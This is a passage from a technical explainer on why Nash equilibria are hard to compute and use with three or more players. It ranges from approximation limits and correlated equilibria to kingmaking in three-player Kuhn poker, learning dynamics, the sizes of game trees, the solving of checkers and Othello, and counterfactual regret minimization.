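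A single player can choose the best strategy, so α = 0. Repeating the step gives ½ for two players, ⅔ for three, ¾ for four and 1 − 1/m for m. Starting from a better method makes little difference, because each added player still increases 1/(1 − α) by 1. The improved guarantee of ½ for three players equals the basic sequence's value for two, so starting from it improves the guarantee for m players only from 1 − 1/m to 1 − 1/(m − 1).

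| Players | Basic sequence, 1 − 1/m | Best guarantee for two or three players, extended one player at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.889 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9899 |

A guarantee of 0.99 for a hundred players is almost useless. If payoffs ran from $0 to $100, a player could still earn nothing when another strategy would earn $99. Even much smaller values can be uninformative in a particular game. In the odd-one-out game, nobody can gain more than 2 by switching, which is ⅔ of the range of payoffs, so every set of strategies is an approximate equilibrium with ε = ⅔.

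The method of Tang and colleagues guarantees about 1 − 1.587/m for large m and is the first to improve on the 1/m term. Earlier methods lowered the largest possible gain in small steps and adjusted the strategies only once, at the end. The new method alternates between small steps and adjustments. When no small step helps, a linear program identifies the players and strategies preventing further progress, and the method moves those players toward better replies. It records these adjustments and gives less weight to players it has already moved. The improvement matters in theory because repeated extension could never achieve it, but it makes little practical difference.

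### Why a fixed guarantee is unlikely for every number of players

All of these guarantees approach 1 as players are added, and this is probably unavoidable. The evidence depends on an assumption called PPAD-ETH, which is stronger than the assumption that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time method. Under PPAD-ETH, finding the end of a path takes time exponential in the length n of the programs that describe it, about 2ⁿ steps, ignoring constants and allowing the exponent to be divided by some power of log n.

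Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, used this assumption to prove that there is some fixed ε for which no method can be much faster than the sampling method of Lipton and colleagues. That left open whether a polynomial-time method could guarantee a larger ε, perhaps 0.9 or 0.99, for any number of players. Under the same assumption, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time method can guarantee that ε.

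The proof starts with a hard two-player game and builds a game with many more players. Each player in the new game submits a list of strategy combinations for the original game, one for each round of a filter. In every round, the filter scores the combinations by how well their strategies would do in the original game against the mix of submissions still in play. It then reduces the weight of low-scoring lists until a fixed share of the total weight remains. Players earn 1 if their list never loses weight and 0 otherwise. If 90% of the weight survives each round, the average payoff after 44 rounds is less than 0.01.

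Suppose that no round's mix of submissions is close to an equilibrium of the old game. The filter then always has enough low-scoring combinations to cut, so a player who submitted a top-scoring combination for every round would almost certainly keep their full weight and earn close to 1. Players who don't do this earn close to 0 on average, so they could gain close to 1 by switching. Therefore, if the players satisfy even ε = 0.99, at least one round's mix must be close to an equilibrium of the old game. A fast method for the new game would thus also find an approximate equilibrium of the old one.

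The number of players this takes depends on ε but not on the size of the old game. For ε = 0.99 it must be more than 100, because the one-player extension reaches 0.99 for 100 players. The construction needs no unproved assumption. It implies that if a polynomial-time method could guarantee one fixed ε below 1 for every fixed number of players, then polynomial-time methods would exist for every other fixed ε, however small.

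### What the proofs of 2026 change

PPAD-ETH is named after the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a different problem, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis was that finding values that satisfy all the conditions takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it with a faster algorithm, found by an internal version of Claude, and a computer-checked proof. An internal OpenAI model independently found a similar result.

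Deng and colleagues point out that these algorithms do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH. They reduce the exponent only by a power of log n, and PPAD-ETH already allows for savings of that size. But a somewhat faster 3-SAT algorithm, such as one that cut the exponent from n to n⁰·⁹, would refute PPAD-ETH as well, because a 3-SAT puzzle can describe the end of a path with a number of variables roughly proportional to the length of the two programs. The refutation of ETH is also a reason to be less confident in an assumption modelled on it.

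None of this makes games easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions. Even if PPAD-ETH failed in a similar way, finding equilibria would still be PPAD-complete.

Another recent result strengthens the case for hardness. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured that finding an approximate equilibrium remains as hard as any problem in PPAD even if a small share of the players may still have a lot to gain by changing strategy. This is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, named after a theorem about proofs that can be checked by reading only a few places. An internal OpenAI model proved it in September 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as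 a quasilinear theorem, meaning that a path problem of size n becomes a game of size n, up to powers of log n. If the size were squared, a problem that needs 2ⁿ steps would become a game of size m = n² that might need only 2 to the power √m steps.

*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) assumed both PCP-for-PPAD and PPAD-ETH to show that the exponent (log N)/ε² in the sampling method is close to the best possible, including when ε shrinks slowly as the game grows. PCP-for-PPAD has since been proved, so this conclusion now depends only on PPAD-ETH. The result of Deng and colleagues never needed PCP-for-PPAD.

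### Games that are easier than the worst case

All these results are about the worst case, where a problem counts as hard if every method is slow on some games, even if most games are easy. The exact solvers described earlier finished many small games in seconds. The hard games in the proofs, with their lawyers and filters, look nothing like a market or a card game. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that in two-player games with independent random payoffs, trying small sets of strategies first usually finds an equilibrium quickly.

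Slightly changing a hard game's payoffs, though, would not make it easy to solve. If every payoff changes by at most 0.001, a player's gain from switching strategies changes by at most 0.002, so an exact equilibrium of the altered game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. A fast method for the altered game would therefore also find a good approximation for the hard one. An analyst needs some reason to think that a real game has helpful structure.

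Deng and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work that a polynomial-time method guarantees an ε of about 0.5 for pairwise games with any number of players. If each player has only two strategies, choosing by coin toss achieves 0.5 in any game, because a player's two average payoffs differ by at most 1 and tossing a coin earns the average of the two. But when there are many players and each is affected by only a few others, guaranteeing any fixed ε below 0.5 is PPAD-hard. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) introduced the model problem behind this result.

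Analysts can also look for a different kind of solution, called a correlated equilibrium. A referee draws an outcome at random from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their part of it. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' parts are independent.

Correlated equilibria are easier to find because the unknowns are the probabilities of whole outcomes, so no products appear. In the odd-one-out game, suppose the referee tells A to show heads. Switching to tails would cost A 2 if B and C both show heads, gain A 2 if both show tails, and make no difference otherwise. A therefore obeys if

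P(heads, heads, heads) ≥ P(heads, tails, tails).

The other five conditions have the same form. Together, the six require three heads to be at least as likely as each outcome with exactly one head, and three tails to be at least as likely as each outcome with exactly one tail. Linear programming can easily handle these linear conditions on eight probabilities.

A game with many players has too many outcomes to list. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed that a correlated equilibrium can still be found in polynomial time for most kinds of game with a compact description, including symmetric, pairwise and congestion games. Their method requires a quick way to calculate average payoffs when players randomise independently. It produces a short list of these independent mixtures, with a probability for each. Finding the best correlated equilibrium, such as the one with the highest total payoff,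 can still be hard. To play a correlated equilibrium, players also need a referee or some other source of shared signals, which many real situations lack.

### Limits on queries and communication

Other limits do not depend on unproved assumptions such as PPAD-ETH, because they count the payoffs a program must look up and ignore its computing time. Suppose each of n players has two strategies, so there are 2ⁿ outcomes, and a program can look up the payoffs for one outcome at a time. Rubinstein proved that, for some small fixed ε, the number of lookups must grow exponentially with n in the worst case, even if a small fixed share of the players could gain more than ε by switching strategies. Sampling methods such as ADIDAS can therefore succeed with few lookups only in games that are easier than the worst case.

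Players who start out knowing only their own payoffs face a similar limit when they exchange messages to reach an approximate equilibrium. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that the number of bits they must exchange can grow exponentially with the number of players, even if they can randomize and a small share of them may stay dissatisfied. Therefore, no procedure for bargaining, adjusting prices or learning from experience can bring every large group of such players near a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time. Approximate correlated equilibria are again easier to reach, since the number of rounds of repeated play required grows only modestly with the size of the group.

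## What an equilibrium does not tell a player when there are three or more

In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player an average payoff of at least the value of the game. With three or more players, a player who knows every equilibrium may still not know what to do or what payoff to expect.

### The equilibria of the odd-one-out game

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that A, B and C show heads. A's advantage from showing heads instead of tails is 2(b + c − 1), and the other players' advantages have the same form. If all three players mix, all three advantages must be zero. Then b + c, a + c and a + b all equal 1, so every probability is ½.

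Suppose A always shows heads. B's advantage from heads is then 2c and C's is 2b. If either of them ever shows heads, the other strictly prefers heads, so the first strictly prefers heads too, and all three show heads. If neither ever does, A is the odd one out and would switch to tails. The same argument applies if A always shows tails. The game therefore has exactly three equilibria: all heads, all tails, and everyone tossing a fair coin.

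Each player averages 0 in all three equilibria, but they are not interchangeable. If A follows the all-heads equilibrium while B and C follow the all-tails one, A loses 2 even though everyone is using an equilibrium strategy. Tossing a coin is safer, but A still loses 1 on average if B and C both show heads. No strategy guarantees A the equilibrium average of 0.

### Deciding which opponent loses

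If B shows heads and C shows tails, A wins 1 with either face, but heads makes C pay and tails makes B pay. Board-game players call it kingmaking when one player decides which of the others does better without changing their own result. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any gain for the opponent is an equal loss for the player.

A cannot see the other coins, so in the odd-one-out game the choice is blind. In three-player Kuhn poker, a player can make it deliberately without leaving equilibrium. In the equilibria that Szafron and colleagues found, player 1 always checks first. Player 2 can then bluff by betting with a jack or a queen. If β is the larger of the two bluffing probabilities, which can be anything from 0 to ¼, the average payoffs in chips per hand are

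player 1: −(½ + β)/24, player 2: −½/24, player 3: (1 + β)/24.

Player 2's payoff does not depend on β. After removing the obviously bad actions, Ganzfried happened to compute two equilibria with different values of β, one with an exact solver and one with Gambit's approximate method.

| Equilibrium | β | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0 | −0.0208 | −0.0208 | +0.0417 |
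| Gambit's approximate method | about 0.16 | −0.0276 | −0.0208 | +0.0484 |
| Most bluffing the family allows | 0.25 | −0.0313 | −0.0208 | +0.0521 |

By bluffing as much as possible, player 2 makes player 1 lose 50% more. The extra loss, one chip every 96 hands, goes to player 3. Player 1 has no defence within this family of equilibria, because player 1's strategy is the same in all of them.

Which player has this power can depend on the pot size. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) studies a variant in which the pot size can vary. With a pot of 5, player 3 can move profit between players 1 and 2 by bluffing slightly more or less often. With a large enough pot, player 1 can move profit from player 2 to player 3.

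Strategies taken from different equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker can also fail to form an equilibrium together. In one equilibrium, player 2 sometimes calls with the queen after player 3 has bet and player 1 has folded. The call breaks even because player 3 bluffs with the jack half the time. In another equilibrium, player 3 bluffs only with the queen. If player 2 follows the first equilibrium and player 3 the second, player 3 must have the ace whenever player 2 makes this call. Szafron and colleagues calculate an example in which player 2's average loss rises from 0.0208 to 0.0313 chips per hand.

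They also identify safer choices. Player 2 should bluff equally often with the jack and the queen, which rules out the bad call, and player 3 should never bluff with the jack after two checks. These choices protect both players' payoffs only if everyone else also plays a strategy from the family.

### How many equilibria a game can have

The number of possible equilibria grows very quickly with the number of players. *The Maximal Number of Regular Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria* (McKelvey and McLennan, 1997) gives a formula for the largest possible number of equilibria in which every player uses all of their strategies. The formula applies to games without numerical coincidences in the payoffs, because such coincidences can produce infinitely many equilibria.

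*Counting derangements and Nash equilibria* (Vidunas, 2014) explains the formula as a card deal. Each player starts with one fewer card than they have strategies. Someone shuffles all the cards together and deals each player as many as they had before. The maximum number of equilibria is the number of deals in which nobody gets back any of their own cards.

When players have two strategies each, they get one card each. Two players can only swap, so there is at most one such equilibrium. Three players can pass their cards clockwise or anticlockwise, so there are at most two. In the earlier game with X, Y and Z, only one of the quadratic equation's two solutions was a valid probability, but in other games both are. With ten strategies each, two players still have at most one equilibrium of this kind, while three players can have 5,280,932.

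Games also have equilibria in which some players leave strategies unused. Hertling and Vujić (2024), in *Maximal number of mixed Nash equilibria in generic games*, constructed games that have two strategies per player and very many equilibria in total.

| Players, with two strategies each | Maximum number of equilibria in which everyone mixes | Total equilibria in the games of Hertling and Vujić |
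|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 37 |
| 5 | 44 | 187 |

For two and three players, the totals of 3 and 9 are the largest possible. Hertling and Vujić conjecture that their totals for more players are also the largest possible.

Most games have far fewer equilibria than the maximum. If all the payoffs are independent random numbers, a large game has one pure equilibrium on average, however many players there are. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the number follows a Poisson distribution. About 37% of such games therefore have no pure equilibrium, 37% have one and 26% have several.

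A single equilibrium can be hard to use too. In *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, Orzech and Rinard (2026) proved with the help of AI that for any number of players from four up, there is a game with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibrium has probabilities that are roots of extremely long polynomials. The polynomial's degree is the number of ways the players can each put in a card and get one back so that nobody gets their own. For ten players the degree is 1,334,961, and every lower power also appears in the polynomial. A player could round the probability and accept an approximate equilibrium, but playing the exact strategy appears to require storing the whole polynomial.

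### Choosing among equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, the players need some way to settle on the same one. Payoffs sometimes help, for instance if one equilibrium is better for everybody, but they do not help in the odd-one-out game, where every player averages 0 in all three equilibria.

Heads and tails also play identical roles in the rules. The general theory of equilibrium selection that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988 requires that the choice not depend on what the strategies are called. Any theory that meets this requirement must select the equilibrium in which everyone tosses a coin. Someone is then the odd one out in three rounds out of four.

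People can often coordinate better than chance by using the names of their options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described an informal test in which people named heads or tails and won a prize if they matched a partner. Of the 42 people who answered, 36 chose heads. If three people chose independently at that rate, all three would match about 63% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses. But the payoff table doesn't show which name people find more obvious, so an analyst would have to observe them to find out.

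Selection rules that use only the payoffs can also be hard to apply. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras write in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) that no remedy for multiple equilibria appears to be both principled and computationally feasible.

### When several players change together

Even in a Nash equilibrium, two players might gain by changing strategies together. In the all-heads equilibrium of the odd-one-out game, if B and C both switch to tails, they each gain 1 and A loses 2.

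In 1959, the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the strong equilibrium, in which no coalition can change its strategies in a way that makes all its members better off. Many games have no strong equilibrium, even with two players. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, give the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

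One can object that such a pact would not last, because each player would then gain by breaking it. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1987, therefore only has to withstand pacts that the members have no reason to break. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof.

The odd-one-out game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. If all three players show heads, B and C can agree to switch to tails while A stays on heads. Neither B nor C can then gain by going back to heads, so the all-heads equilibrium fails. The all-tails equilibrium fails in the same way. In the third equilibrium, where everyone tosses a coin, B and C can agree to show tails, which earns them an average of ½ each. Either of them would lose by breaking this agreement, so this equilibrium also fails.

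*Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) defines equilibria that withstand joint changes of strategy by k players. These become rarer as k grows, and a game may have none beyond a certain k.

Liu and colleagues instead look for the strategies that leave coalitions with the least to gain by deviating. They measure this as the average gain per member, assuming that members can share what they win, and they allow correlated strategies. A solution always exists, because some set of strategies must make the largest average gain as small as possible.

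In the odd-one-out game, the smallest achievable value is ½. Suppose B and C both switch to whichever face A shows less often. A is then the odd one out at least half the time, so B and C average at least ½ each. The other two pairs could do the same. Since the game is zero-sum, at least one pair averages 0 or less per member before switching, and that pair gains at least ½ each. If everyone tosses a coin, no coalition can gain more than ½ each, whereas in the all-heads equilibrium a pair can gain 1 each. By this measure, tossing coins is more stable than agreeing on a face.

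Finding these strategies in large games is NP-hard even if players can only deviate alone. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast when the network of influence between players is simple enough.

### Whether players would learn an equilibrium

Economists often defend Nash equilibrium by saying that players will find one through experience. This is plausible for the odd-one-out game. If A and B show heads and C shows tails, only C would gain by changing, so C switches to heads and play settles.

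Players may not reach equilibrium in a three-player version of matching pennies that the economist James Jordan studied in 1993. B wants to match A, C wants to match B, and A wants to differ from C. Each player gets 1 for succeeding and −1 for failing. In the only equilibrium, everyone tosses a coin and averages 0. Suppose instead that all three start with heads, and after each round any player who failed switches. A switches to tails, then B follows, then C. A then goes back to heads, B and C follow again, and after six steps all three are back to heads.

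Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 and 2006 that for every learning rule in a broad class, there is a game with a pure equilibrium that the players may never reach. Under these rules, a player knows at most their own payoffs and what everyone did in the previous round. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) calls these rules simple adaptive dynamics.

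To see why, suppose each player in Jordan's game can also stand their coin on its edge, and that this is a player's best choice only when both of the others do it. Three coins on edge is then a pure equilibrium. A player who is already making their best reply must not move, because they don't know the others' payoffs, so they can't rule out that the current position is an equilibrium. At each step of the six-step cycle, only one player is not making their best reply, so only one coin can go on edge. The payoffs can be set so that the other two are still making their best replies afterwards. The first player then has to move again, and the three coins never stand on edge together.

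Biggar and colleagues consider rules that can use all the players' payoffs and current mixed strategies. One such rule is to pick an equilibrium and have everyone move straight toward it. This always works, but calculating the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They know of no rule with quickly computed steps that reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. They conjecture that such a rule can exist only if all PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. The conjecture covers even rules that would take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium. They proved a weaker version, which says that if such a rule also came with a quickly computed measure of progress, PPAD would equal a smaller class of problems. Most researchers doubt that the two classes are equal.

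A rule that fails in some games might still work in most. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer tested this in 2013 with two-player games that had many strategies and random payoffs. Their players scored each strategy by what it would have earned, giving less weight to older results, and chose higher-scoring strategies more often. Play settled at a single point, settled at one of many, or fluctuated chaotically, depending on how quickly the players forgot older results and how opposed their interests were.

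James Sanders, Farmer and Galla extended the analysis to more players in 2018. For games with very many strategies, they calculated which combinations of memory and responsiveness lead to a single stable outcome. The range of these combinations shrinks toward nothing as the number of players grows, so they concluded that cycles and chaos are normal in complicated games with many players. Even when play settles, players who forget quickly or respond weakly choose almost at random, so the outcome can be far from a Nash equilibrium.

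Johnston and colleagues reached results that seem to point the other way. They also study typical games, but only those with a pure equilibrium and in which no player is indifferent between two of their own choices. In their rule, each player randomly either repeats their last choice or switches to a best reply. Play is certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually if, from every combination of choices that isn't one, chains of single-player best replies lead to every pure equilibrium. They proved that, as the number of strategies grows, the share of games with this property approaches 98.7% for three players and 99.998% for four, but zero for two. Extra players help here because they provide more ways out of a cycle.

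The two sets of results are compatible. Sanders and colleagues studied players who adjust their probabilities gradually, while Johnston and colleagues studied players who jump around at random until they happen to reach an equilibrium. The Johnston theorem also sets no limit on how long this takes. A random game with ten players and ten strategies each has ten billion combinations of choices and, on average, one pure equilibrium. The players may have to try a large share of the combinations before they reach an equilibrium, and more than a third of large random games have no pure equilibrium.

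### What simple learning does achieve

Simple learning rules do reliably lead to a weaker kind of equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned per round by using the best single strategy throughout, given what the others did. A player can keep regret low by gradually favouring the strategies that would have done best so far. With ten strategies and payoffs from 0 to 1, a standard rule of this kind keeps regret below about 0.011 over 10,000 rounds, however many other players there are and whatever they do.

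If all players have almost no regret, the record of their play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over outcomes from which no player could gain by committing to a single strategy in advance while the others play as before. It is weaker than an ordinary correlated equilibrium because a player might still gain by switching strategies after learning their own part of the outcome.

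Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium, but the difference is small in a two-player zero-sum game, because the average payoffs still equal the value of the game and the players' average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Neither has to hold with three players. In Jordan's game, each player succeeds in four of the six steps of the cycle and so averages ⅓. A player who always showed the same face would average 0, so nobody has any regret. The record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the players never settle, and all of them earn more than in the only Nash equilibrium.

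A coarse correlated equilibrium can also be much worse for a player than any Nash equilibrium. In the odd-one-out game, suppose B and C always match each other, showing heads in half the rounds and tails in the other half, while A tosses a separate coin. A loses 1 per round on average and would lose as much by always showing either face. B and C gain ½ each on average, and either would do worse by sticking to one face. No player has any regret, yet A would average 0 in any Nash equilibrium. An analyst who knows only that the players have learned to avoid regret therefore cannot tell whether two of them have ended up working together against the third.

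Learning can still produce good strategies in particular games. Ganzfried cites earlier work in which a regret-minimizing program for three-player Kuhn poker found strategies where no player could gain more than 0.0045 by changing strategy alone. Programs trained by self-play have also beaten expert players at much larger poker games. But no general theorem guarantees such results with more than two players, so researchers have to check the strategies after the program finds them.

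## Sequential games with too many positions to solve

In the odd-one-out game, all the players move once, at the same time. Chess, poker and Diplomacy last many turns, and a full solution has to cover every situation that could come up. Even with two players, there may be more of these than any computer could examine.

### Game trees and backward induction

A game tree starts from the opening position and splits into one branch for each possible move, then splits again for each reply, until every branch ends in a payoff. Suppose the odd-one-out players show their coins in turn, so B sees A's coin and C sees both. The tree then has one position for A, two for B, four for C and eight final outcomes, 15 in all.

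If nothing is hidden, an analyst can solve the tree by backward induction, which starts with the last move. If A and B have shown the same face, C matches them, because C would lose 2 by differing. If A and B differ, C earns 1 either way and decides which of them pays. B moves before C and can get 0 by matching A. If B differs, B earns 1 when C sides with B and loses 2 when C sides with A. If C would toss a coin, B would lose an average of ½ by differing, so B matches A and nobody pays. If C would always side with B, B differs and A loses 2. A's result therefore depends on C's kingmaking, which cannot arise in a two-player zero-sum game.

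If each position offers about b moves and a game lasts d moves, there are roughly bᵈ possible games. Othello offers about ten moves per turn and lasts about 58 moves, so it has roughly 10⁵⁸ possible games. Many of these games pass through the same positions, so there are far fewer distinct positions, around 10²⁸.

An analyst of a two-player zero-sum game can skip much of the game tree. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is considering another. If Black has a winning reply to the second move, White can reject that move without checking Black's other replies. Alpha-beta search applies this idea throughout the tree. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) explains that, in the best case, when the search always tries the best move first, it examines only about b^(d/2) positions, where b is the number of moves available at each position and d is the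 search depth. The shortcut is much weaker with three players, since a reply that is good for the second player may also be good for the first.

### Positions, information sets and strategies

If the odd-one-out players take turns but keep their coins covered, the tree still has 15 positions. B doesn't know which of two positions the game has reached, and C doesn't know which of four, so each player has one information set and two strategies. With the coins visible, C has four information sets and can choose a face for each, which gives C 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies.

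In general, a player with k information sets and m moves at each has mᵏ strategies. The table shows what happens if more players join the line and everyone can see the earlier coins.

| Place in the line | Information sets | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 4 |
| 3rd | 4 | 16 |
| 5th | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10th | 512 | about 10¹⁵⁴ |

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that Leduc hold'em, a research version of poker with only six cards, has 288 information sets and more than 10⁸⁶ strategies. Solvers avoid the payoff table for both Leduc hold'em and three-player Kuhn poker.

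### How large well-known games are

In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. Limit games fix the size of every bet, while no-limit games let players bet almost any amount up to everything they have. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted 3.16 × 10¹⁷ positions in heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em but only 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, which group positions that a player cannot tell apart. After the last public card, for example, the opponent could hold any of 990 pairs of cards. Treating hands as the same if they differ only in the names of the suits reduces the number of information sets to 1.38 × 10¹³.

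| Game | Players | What is hidden | Approximate size of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up limit hold'em | 2 | opponent's cards | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Othello | 2 | nothing | 10⁵⁸ |
| Chess | 2 | nothing | 10¹²³ |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | 2 | opponent's cards | 6 × 10¹⁶⁴ |
| Go | 2 | nothing | 10³⁶⁰ |
| Stratego | 2 | identity of opponent's pieces | 10⁵³⁵ |
| Diplomacy | 7 | the others' orders for the turn | 10⁹⁰⁰ |

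The no-limit figure is for a version used in computer competitions, where each player starts with $20,000 and can bet any whole number of dollars above a minimum. The figures for Go and Stratego come from *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022). Those for chess and Diplomacy come from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020).

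A game's tree is larger than its set of positions. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* bases its estimate on a random sample of two million positions tested for legality. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

Diplomacy is a board game about war and alliances in Europe. Each turn, all seven players write orders for their units and reveal them together. A player can have up to 17 units with about 26 valid orders each, which allows roughly 10²⁴ combinations for that player alone, while a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. Anthony and colleagues estimate that a single turn of Diplomacy offers between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of everyone's orders.

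### Solving checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that it is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In a project that began in 1989, they worked backward from the end of the game, finding the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forward from the start for lines of play that reached the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and the two searches could meet.

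The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, even on very optimistic assumptions, alpha-beta search without the database would have to examine about 10²¹.

Researchers call this a weak solution because it gives a strategy that never loses from the starting position but does not give the result of every position. A strong solution would do both. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of the starting position. In the board game Hex, for example, the first player can always win, but nobody knows how on a large board.

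Takizawa (2023) weakly solved Othello in *Othello is Solved*, showing that it is also a draw. Takizawa used an existing Othello program to estimate the results of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, then picked 2,587 that would prove a draw if the estimates were right. Confirming them meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions. The program searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, fewer than one in every six billion in the game. The resulting strategy never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. Takizawa suggested that chess might be the next major game to be solved, though perhaps not without a theoretical breakthrough.

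### Why hidden information is harder than size

Heads-up limit hold'em has fewer positions than checkers, but nobody solved it until 2015. Backward induction relies on solving the end of a game without knowing how the players got there. Hidden information makes this impossible. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a coin game.

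One player, the owner, tosses a coin and looks at it in secret. The owner can sell the coin to the other player, the guesser, and gains $0.50 if it shows heads or loses $0.50 if it shows tails. Or the owner can play, and the guesser then has to name the face. The guesser wins $1 from the owner if right and pays the owner $1 if wrong.

Suppose the guesser says heads with probability g. When the coin shows heads, the owner earns 0.50 by selling or an average of 1 − 2g by playing. When it shows tails, the owner earns −0.50 by selling or an average of 2g − 1 by playing. In the table, the owner always takes the better option.

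| Probability of guessing heads | Owner's payoff with heads | Owner's payoff with tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ½ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| ¼ | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The guesser does best with g = ¼. If the two sale prices were swapped, making tails the valuable face, the best choice would be g = ¾. The guesser moves only after the owner has decided not to sell, and the swap changes nothing in that part of the game, but the sale prices still matter because they affect which coins the owner is willing to play. Similarly, a poker player who faces a large bet needs to know what the opponent would have done with other cards.

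Hidden information also increases the memory needed to solve a game. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013) notes that a program searching a game like checkers can discard each branch once it has the result, so it needs memory only in proportion to the length of the game. The best solvers of the time would have needed hundreds of terabytes for heads-up limit hold'em, because they had to store the whole strategy.

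### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which researchers introduced in 2007, made much larger poker games solvable. It has a program play against itself many times and works as follows:

1. At every information set, give each action the same probability.
2. Calculate what each action would earn if the player had done everything possible to reach that information set and everyone then followed their current strategies. Weight the result by the probability that chance and the other players would allow the game to get there.
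3. Subtract what the player's current mix of actions earns at that information set. The difference is the action's regret, which the program adds to a running total.
4. In the next round, choose among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. If there are none, choose all actions equally often.
5. Repeat, and take the average of the strategies from all rounds.

"Counterfactual" refers to the assumption in step 2 that the player tried to reach the information set, whether or not the current strategy would lead there.

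In the coin game, the owner starts by selling half the time and the guesser by saying heads half the time. Playing then earns the owner an average of 0 whether the coin shows heads or tails. The owner would have done better to sell every heads and play every tails, and does so in round two. Every coin in play now shows tails, so from round three the guesser always says tails. The owner would now do better to play heads and sell tails, and after two more rounds begins to do so some of the time. The strategies keep shifting, but the guesser's average probability of saying heads approaches ¼.

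CFR works because a player who has little regret at each information set also has little regret about the strategy as a whole. The program therefore needs only a few numbers for each action at each information set, not a list of strategies. Low regret guarantees average strategies close to equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games, and Ganzfried notes that CFR is known to fail on some small three-player games.

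Oskari Tammelin found a faster version called CFR+. Its main change is to reset any negative total to zero. In the coin game, the guesser's total for heads becomes strongly negative while the owner is playing only tails. Under ordinary CFR, the guesser can't say heads again until that total rises back above zero. With CFR+, the guesser can switch as soon as heads becomes the better guess. In the tests reported in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), CFR+ was more than ten times as fast.

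### Solving heads-up limit hold'em

Bowling, Tammelin and colleagues used CFR+ to solve heads-up limit hold'em. They compressed the program's running totals and strategy from 262 terabytes to under 11. A cluster of 200 computers ran 1,579 rounds of CFR+ in 68.5 days. The strategy of the resulting program, Cepheus, is very close to an equilibrium but not exactly one.

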